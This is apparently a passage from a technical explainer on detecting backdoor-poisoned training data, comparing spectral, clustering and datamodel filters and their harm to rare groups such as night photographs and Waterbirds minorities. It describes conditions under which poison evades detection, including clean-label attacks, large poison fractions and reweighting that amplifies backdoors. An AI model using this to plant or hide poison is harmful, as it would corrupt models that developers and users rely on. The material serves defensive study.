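| Labels kept | 5% | 26.1% | 9.2% | 18.5% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Labels kept | 10% | 50.6% | 24.7% | 44.1% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The paper defines the poisoned share as a percentage of the whole training set. By that definition, every image in the target class would be poisoned in the last row, so the percentages for the clean-label attacks may be relative to the target class instead.

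The strongest-feature method kept attack success below 4% in every test. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in the first six tests, so the strongest-feature method had an advantage only in the last two. SPECTRE hardly affected the first attack, although it found nearly all the poisoned images in most of Hayase's own one-pixel tests. Results from one network and attack evidently do not carry over reliably to another.

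The method also removes many clean images. In the first attack, at most 750 of the 5,000 removed images were poisoned, so at least 4,250 were clean. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. On an unpoisoned dataset, some feature would still be the strongest, so the method would remove 5,000 clean images.

### When a natural feature is stronger

The assumption failed at first in the second attack, where 5% of the training set was poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues used their knowledge of the poisoned images to compute how strongly the backdoor affected each training image. They then measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It was only 60.9%, compared with 50% for random scores.

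A random half of this training set contains about 1,250 poisoned images. That was enough for the networks to learn the backdoor fully, so one more made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. When the researchers trained on random 30% subsets instead, with about 750 poisoned images each, the AUROC rose to 99.3%. The argument for the assumption implies that there must be a steep rise somewhere between no poisoned examples and all of them, but that may not be where the method measures it. A defender who does not know the poison fraction would have to try several subset sizes, training a new set of networks for each.

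A rare but legitimate type of image can also be stronger than a backdoor. Suppose a network misclassifies infrared photographs of cats unless it has trained on some, and training on 500 of them raises the margin from −8 to 8. Their average strength is 0.032, compared with 0.024 for the marked planes above, so the method would tend to select the infrared photographs first.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that an exact search would return exactly the poisoned images if the backdoor's lead in strength exceeded 2*pC*√*e* × *n*^(1/4), where *p* is the number of poisoned images, *n* the size of the training set, *e* the mean squared error of the datamodel, and *C* an unspecified constant. For 750 poisoned images among 50,000, the lead must exceed about 22,000 × *C*√*e*. In the examples above, a single image changes the margin by a few hundredths at most, so unless *C* is tiny, the datamodel's error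 would have to be almost zero. Esfandiari and colleagues add that the version with a guarantee takes exponential time in the worst case. The evidence for the practical method is therefore experimental.

### Rare groups with the same scores as poison

Suppose a class contains 4,600 ordinary photographs of birds, 200 correct but unusual photographs taken at night, and 200 poisoned images. Along the direction a spectral detector picks out, the ordinary photographs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The night photographs and the poisoned images each have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.

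| Group | Number | Average squared distance from the overall mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 4,600 | 1.4 |
| Night photographs | 200 | 55.2 |
| Poisoned images | 200 | 55.2 |

If the developer expects at most 200 poisoned images, the rule of Tran and colleagues removes 300. If the two unusual groups have the same distribution, about 150 of those will be poisoned and 150 will be night photographs. The training set then still contains about 50 poisoned images and has lost three quarters of its night photographs. Removing all 400 unusual images eliminates the poison, but also every night photograph.

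If the groups have the same mean and spread, their average scores are equal. If their full distributions also match, no score computed from these rows can separate the groups better than chance. The developer then needs other information, such as when each photograph was taken, where it came from, or a representation in which the groups differ.

Small groups tend to get high outlier scores even without an attack. In *FairOD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020) simulated two groups and made one progressively smaller relative to the other. The smaller group's outlier scores rose, and the detector flagged a larger share of it. The detector learns what is normal mostly from the larger group.

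### Evidence of harm to minority groups

In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this conflict on Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 training images of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The rarest group is water birds on land. The researchers poisoned 1% of the training set with a backdoor and clustered the network's representations within each class. The smallest cluster contained 98.5% of the poisoned images and 93.4% of the rarest group, but only 12.5% of the common groups.

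This clustering comes from a method that gives rare groups more influence during training. Activation clustering is similar but would discard the small cluster. Choosing the number of clusters by the silhouette score did not separate the poison from the rare birds either. This may be because some of the poisoned images showed land birds on land but were labelled "water bird", so they shared a background and a label with the rare birds.

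The researchers then applied EPIC, the filter that drops examples with isolated gradients. Accuracy on the worst-classified group was 41%, compared with 55% when the minority examples stayed in the training set.

Giving rare examples more weight does not solve the problem, because it can give poisoned examples more weight too. In one of the paper's experiments, reweighting raised the attack success rate from 0% to over 97%. Combining reweighting with filtering did not help either. A filter strict enough to stop the attack removed too many minority examples, while a lenient one left enough poison for the reweighting to amplify. The researchers also prove that, under certain assumptions, a rule based only on the training loss cannot tell minority examples from poison.

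The harm depends on the detector and the group. *Picket* (2020) compares four detectors on two tables of personal data, Adult and Marketing. The researchers added random noise to 20% of the rows, then removed the 20% that each detector scored as most unusual. To form the groups, they added an attribute's most common values to the majority until it covered more than 80% of rows, and put the remaining values in the minority. The table shows the percentage of clean minority rows kept minus the percentage of clean majority rows kept, in percentage points.

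| Dataset and attribute | Isolation forest | One-class SVM | RVAE | Picket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | −44.5 | −3.3 | −2.6 | −5.2 |
| Marketing, language | −56.3 | −47.4 | −7.5 | −37.4 |
| Marketing, ethnicity | −17.6 | −22.6 | −7.6 | −6.1 |
| Marketing, age | +7.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +2.2 |

An isolation forest flags rows that a few random cuts separate from the rest, and a one-class SVM draws a boundary around most of the data. RVAE and Picket flag rows that a neural network reconstructs badly, which makes them more similar to factorisation. All four removed a larger share of the language minority, but the gap ranged from 8 to 56 points. A developer who compares detectors only on how much corruption they find would miss these differences.

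Mixing data from several sources can create a minority too. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for captioned images and tests it on clean data from CC3M and COCO. The filter removed 5% of the CC3M examples when it screened them alone. In an equal mixture of CC3M with the COCO training and validation sets, it removed 41.4% of the CC3M examples and 5.7% of those from COCO validation.

Better coverage of the clean data can reduce such mistakes. SAGE's filter wrongly removed about 180 to 220 images when Han and colleagues drew its verified clean examples evenly from all classes, compared with about 1,500 to 2,200 when they didn't balance the classes. Including verified examples from known rare groups might also help, but the experiment balanced only the classes.

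Shekhar and colleagues instead train a detector to flag the same share of every group while keeping the ranking within each group. This protects minority groups when corruption is equally common in every group. But if all the poisoned examples belong to one group, flagging equal shares would leave some of them in place and remove clean examples from the other groups. The method also needs group labels during training, which many datasets lack.

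### Checking the representation

A developer can start with the singular values of each label's centred matrix. If the largest is well above the second, many rows may share an unusual direction. In Tran's experiment, the ratio of the first to the second was 1.07 for birds alone and 1.34 with the marked planes. But 200 night photographs would raise the largest value as much as 200 poisoned images with the same mean and spread. An ordinary set of singular values also does not rule out a small attack, because twenty poisoned rows among 5,000, at a distance of 8, add only 0.25 to the variance along their direction.

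These ratios are easier to interpret when compared across classes. If nine classes have ratios near 1.1 and the tenth has 1.4, the tenth deserves a closer look. The comparison is weaker when the classes naturally differ in variety, or when an attacker has targeted several of them. Network training is also partly random, and Tamang's false alarms on clean images differed between runs, so the developer should repeat the comparison several times.

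The developer can test whether a direction depends on a few extreme rows by splitting the class into random halves and fitting each half separately. A single extreme row is in only one half, so the direction it creates should not appear in the other. A group of 200 rows will have about 100 in each half, and both fits should find nearly the same direction. Agreement is evidence of a repeated pattern, but the pattern could be a trigger or something harmless, such as night-time photography. If the representations come from one network trained on all the data, the halves are not fully independent. Training a separate network on each half is a stricter test, but half the poisoned examples may be too few to create the backdoor.

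Comparing the network trained on the suspect data with a separately trained model can help explain why a group stands out. If the group stands out only in the suspect network, that network may have learned to amplify a trigger, or it may have learned a natural shortcut, like the tennis ball. If the group stands out in both, its images probably differ from the rest in a more general way, such as in their lighting, their source or how well their labels match their content.

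Agreement between several measures does not prove that an example is poisoned. On clean CC3M data, the filter in *TraceGuard* removed only 5% of all examples but 43.5% of those that ranked in the top tenth on at least three of its six features.

Someone should then look at the flagged group. According to *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), people are much better than automated methods at recognising poisoned examples whose labels an attacker has changed. For clean-label attacks, records of where and when the developer obtained the examples may be more useful than inspection.

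### Planting known corruptions

The most direct test is to add known corruptions to a copy of the dataset, run the whole detection procedure and count how many it misses. The detector must not have access to the list of planted examples, so Tamang's software uses the list only in the final evaluation. The developer should also screen the original data, because a large planted group could hide a smaller group of real corruptions.

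Suppose a detector misses none of 300 independent planted examples. If its true miss rate were *m*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *m* is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%. With one miss in 300, the bound would be about 1.6%. Both bounds apply only to the kind of corruption the developer planted. Finding 300 randomly changed labels is weak evidence that the detector will find labels that annotators confuse systematically, and no evidence that it will find clean-label backdoors.

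Treating examples as independent is a reasonable approximation for scattered label errors, but not for 300 images with the same trigger. Those images share a direction in one trained network, so the detector tends to find or miss them together, as SPECTRE did for some pairs of labels. For a backdoor, each independent attack and training run counts as one test. If the detector succeeds in all of five runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 45%. Bringing the bound below 5% requires 59 successful runs without a failure.

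The planted groups should also vary in size, because detection can fail for large groups as well as small ones. In Tamang's CIFAR-10 tests, the AUROC of the spectral score fell from 0.93 when 1% of the training set was poisoned to 0.81 at 5% and 0.55 at 10%.

The same method can measure harm to rare groups. The developer adds, for example, 200 verified night photographs to a class and counts how many the filter removes. If the filter finds every planted backdoor image but also removes 150 of these photographs, its high recall leaves the model with fewer night scenes to learn from.
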